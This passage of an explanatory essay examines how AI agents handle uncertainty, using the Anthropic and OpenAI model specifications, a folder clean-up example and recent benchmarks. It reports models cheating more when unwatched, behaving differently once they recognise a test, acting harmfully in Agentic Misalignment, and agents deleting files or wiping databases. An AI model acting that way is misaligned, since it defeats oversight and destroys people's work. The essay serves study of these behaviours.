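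Making no decision whenever a cost is missing is too strict. Suppose the student has an 80% chance of dropping out, and the only known cost is 1,000 for a missed case. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 800, so support is the better choice unless unnecessary support costs more than 4,000. If nobody thinks it could cost that much, offering support is a hedged action even though its exact cost is unknown.

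### What a coherent model can still get wrong

A model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are wrong. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found this pattern when they offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their own chances, but every model was overconfident, which led many to accept too many contracts. After several failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

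A model's decisions can also become more consistent with its beliefs while those beliefs get less precise. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model navigating a small grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity. After reasoning, its moves fitted those beliefs better, but the beliefs were more spread out.

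If a model's stated confidence follows its decision, agreement between the two is weak evidence of good judgement. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 3's stated confidence on a set of factual questions depended much more on whether it chose to answer than on whether it was right.

None of these tests would reveal a missing category. A model that took the fallen exhaust pipe for a box could drive on and still be consistent with its stated probabilities, whether its instructions gave a threshold, a pair of penalties or a bet. The kidney and Werewolf prompts avoid this problem by asking whether one thing is true or false, which covers every possibility. A doctor choosing among several diagnoses may not have the correct one on the list.

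A model can also have accurate probabilities and act on them consistently, but weigh harms differently from the people who use it. When the triage prompts didn't specify how harmful each kind of error was, the inferred weight on missed emergencies varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning. A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different weights. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital decide how heavily to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, then use a sample of locally reviewed cases to find the threshold that best achieves that balance. This also helps when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as it still ranks patients correctly and the relationship between its estimates and actual outcomes stays stable.

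## What developers tell models to do when a situation is unclear

The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every situation its users will put it in, so it can't choose a threshold for each one, as a hospital can for a single screening decision. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore publish long documents on how their models should behave (Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec) and use them in training.

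### Reasons, rules and defaults

Earlier versions of Anthropic's constitution listed standalone rules. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the version published in January 2026 also explains the reasons behind each principle, to help Claude generalize to new situations. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) likewise describes a move away from a simple list.

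A made-up example shows why reasons might help. A model with the rule "ask before deleting a file" has to decide whether overwriting counts as deleting. If it also knows that the rule is meant to prevent permanent loss of work, it doesn't need to answer that question, because overwriting can lose work too. But people may find it harder to predict what a model will conclude from a reason than from a rule.

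OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defends the use of default instructions. In theory, a model could work out from general principles whether someone who asks for code also wants an explanation. OpenAI considered this impractical to do on the fly and thought it would make models less predictable, so it preferred to specify a default that users and developers can override.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, gives judgement a larger role. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

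The table sorts some of OpenAI's instructions by what they tell a model to do with its uncertainty. The 2026 entries follow Mowshowitz's account.

| Instruction | Version | Type |
|---|---|---|
| If it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject, assume the earlier context still applies when that is plausible | 2025 | Commit |
| Follow the default style unless the context suggests another | 2025 | Commit |
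| If a request is ambiguous, cover every reading where possible | 2026 | Hedge |
| Offer a safer alternative | 2026 | Hedge |
| Ask, where appropriate, when an action depends on an assumption about what the user wants | 2025 | Ask |
| Check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection | 2026 | Ask |
| If two of the highest-level rules conflict, do nothing | 2025 | Abstain |

The instructions to commit mostly apply where a mistake does little harm. For example, a model that wrongly assumes the user is still on the same subject wastes one reply. Doing nothing is a sensible default for the highest-level rules because most of them are prohibitions, and a model that does nothing usually breaks none of them.

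Cases are hard when no single response suits every interpretation and asking a clarifying question would be burdensome. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for not teaching a model what to do when considerations conflict, because several considerations already support the answer in each.

### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose someone tells an agent to clean up a shared folder. The files may be temporary output that nobody needs, or they may include a colleague's only copy of some results. OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a similar example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. It advises models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse.

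Listing the files, checking who owns them and searching for other copies are safe under either reading, but deleting the files is safe under only one. The next table uses made-up losses and assumes a 10% chance that the folder holds the only copy.

| Action | Loss if temporary (0.9) | Loss if only copy (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leave them alone | 10 | 0 | 9 |
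| Move them to a holding folder | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Ask, with an answer in a minute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, with an answer tomorrow | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Moving the files is the hedged action. The user gets a tidy folder, and the colleague loses a few minutes looking for the results. With these numbers, deleting is better than moving only if the chance that the files are the only copy is below about 0.1%.

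Asking is slightly better still if the user is at the keyboard, and much worse if the whole job has to wait overnight. The agent can also move the files, finish everything else, and ask in its final message whether to delete them. The question then takes only a few seconds of the user's time, because no work depends on the answer.

The new Spec advises models to cover every reading or offer a safer alternative, which supports using the holding folder. A model that reasons from purposes, as Anthropic wants Claude to, should also choose the folder, because the person presumably wants less clutter and doesn't want to destroy a colleague's work.

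Moving files isn't always safe. It can break a program that reads them from their old location, and a holding folder that empties itself after 30 days only delays the deletion. If the user needs disk space, the agent has to move the files to another disk. It also shouldn't put confidential files where more people can read them.

The user could also tell the agent to delete everything and stop asking. In the October update, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports Claude Opus's answer that it made no practical difference given what users could already do. In the folder case, a user who gave that instruction would be accepting a risk to somebody else.

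### When the uncertain category is "test or real use"

Developers often test agents in simulated offices and computer systems, so an agent may suspect that nothing it does is real. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec has a top-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a test, and it can finish faster by wiping a database. Wiping the database has a loss of 0 in a test and 1,000 in real use, so the expected loss is 10. A slower method that keeps the database has a loss of 2 either way, so it is better. At 99.9% confidence, the expected loss from wiping would fall to 1, and wiping would have the lower expected loss. An agent that follows OpenAI's rule keeps the database at any level of confidence. This resembles the worst-case planning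 in Lavaland, and it protects the database when the agent is wrongly certain that it is in a test.

If a model behaves the same way in testing and in real use, it doesn't need to work out which one it is in. Its developers can also use tests to see how it will behave for users. The exception for explicit instructions lets an engineer ask an agent to wipe a scratch database. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects of an action are just as real.

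In Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, harmful behaviour was far more common when the model said it believed the scenario was real. This correlation doesn't establish that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run. Perhaps in some runs the model paid more attention to implausible details, which made it both suspicious and careful. Or it may have chosen an action first and then described the situation to fit it.

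A model's stated beliefs may also be unstable. In a discussion of metagaming, a broad category that includes behaving better because the model suspects a safety test, OpenAI notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, or switch between stated beliefs.

Experiments that change what the model is told avoid some of these problems. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

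| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 was more consistent, cheating in more than half its runs with or without the line. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, but its rate depends heavily on what it is told, so its behaviour in a recognisable test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. It did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the table covers only one task.

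Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a different pattern when they compared how six OpenAI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially. The right purpose and a wrong one shifted the rate in opposite directions.

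These two results may be compatible. In the added line, peralice also told the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose. A model that recognises a test still has to guess what kind it is, and a model that thinks it is being graded on speed has a reason to ignore a warning. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. That finding is a correlation, but the experiment with stated purposes supports a causal explanation.

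Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to measure how often awareness of being tested matters. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, a judge linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the behaviour got better or worse. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the other safety results.

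### Whether agents notice what is missing

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Model Spec and reports overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for later GPT-5 models. Those tests used only text conversations and did not cover agents, which can delete files.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 practical tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory. They combined five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its tools. Each agent received either full instructions or a version in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do) were vague or missing. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

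When the goal was unclear, the agents' task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. When the constraints were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. In the folder example, the goal is clear but the constraints are not, because nobody has mentioned the colleague.

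The 73-point fall shows that an agent can complete a task without any sign that something went wrong. It doesn't mean the agents were reckless. Huang and colleagues checked every run against the full list of constraints, including ones the agent had never seen, and gave the agents tools that made it possible to break them. Some of the unseen constraints may have been hard to guess.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the same task with full instructions. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of runs, succeeds in 10% of those, and succeeds 60% of the time with full instructions. Answers would then raise its overall success rate by 0.3 × 50, or 15 percentage points. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes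 that the answer to one question would supply all the missing information.

Even so, Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would mainly help agents finish incomplete work and would not prevent most constraint violations. This is probably because an agent can carry on without knowing a constraint but gets stuck and has to ask when it has no clear goal. How often agents asked also varied more between harnesses than between models. A model trained to ask at the right moments may therefore behave differently when a customer runs it in other software.

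### Looking before asking

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves, while carefully controlling side effects. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this view, based on 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

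In one of their examples, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know about the lost confirmations, so asking may not help, and the agent has to read the records.

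Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but the agent can discover all of them. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the instruction left out those requirements than when it included them. The agents often fixed the reported problem without finding the rule behind it, never opened the relevant record, or ignored evidence in their own test output. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, instead of as a complete specification, raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with following it literally, but they still did worse than with full instructions.

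The user who asked for the clean-up may be just as poorly informed. If the agent asks whether the files are temporary, the user may say yes without knowing that a colleague saved something there last week. The names of the files' owners are better evidence, and the agent can check them without taking up anyone else's time.

### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asks about everything is safe but tiresome, and a user who gets twenty pointless questions a day may start saying yes without reading them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. A benchmark can encourage agents to ask too often. The instructions for building *ClarEval* (2026) call for coding problems that an agent can't solve correctly without asking, and an agent tested only on such problems would lose nothing by always asking.

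*CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, and measures what share of an agent's questions match something missing from the task. An agent that asked one question per task could score at most 84% (419 ÷ 499), because the complete tasks have nothing missing.

ClarifyGPT, an older method that *CONTRA* uses for comparison, looks for questions whose answers would change the program's output. It has a model write several programs for the same request, runs them on the same inputs, and asks a question if their outputs differ. Suppose the request is to remove duplicates from the list 3, 1, 3. One program returns 3, 1 and another sorts the result into 1, 3, so ClarifyGPT should ask whether the order matters.

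With the folder, this check would prompt a question only if at least one of the model's plans kept the files.
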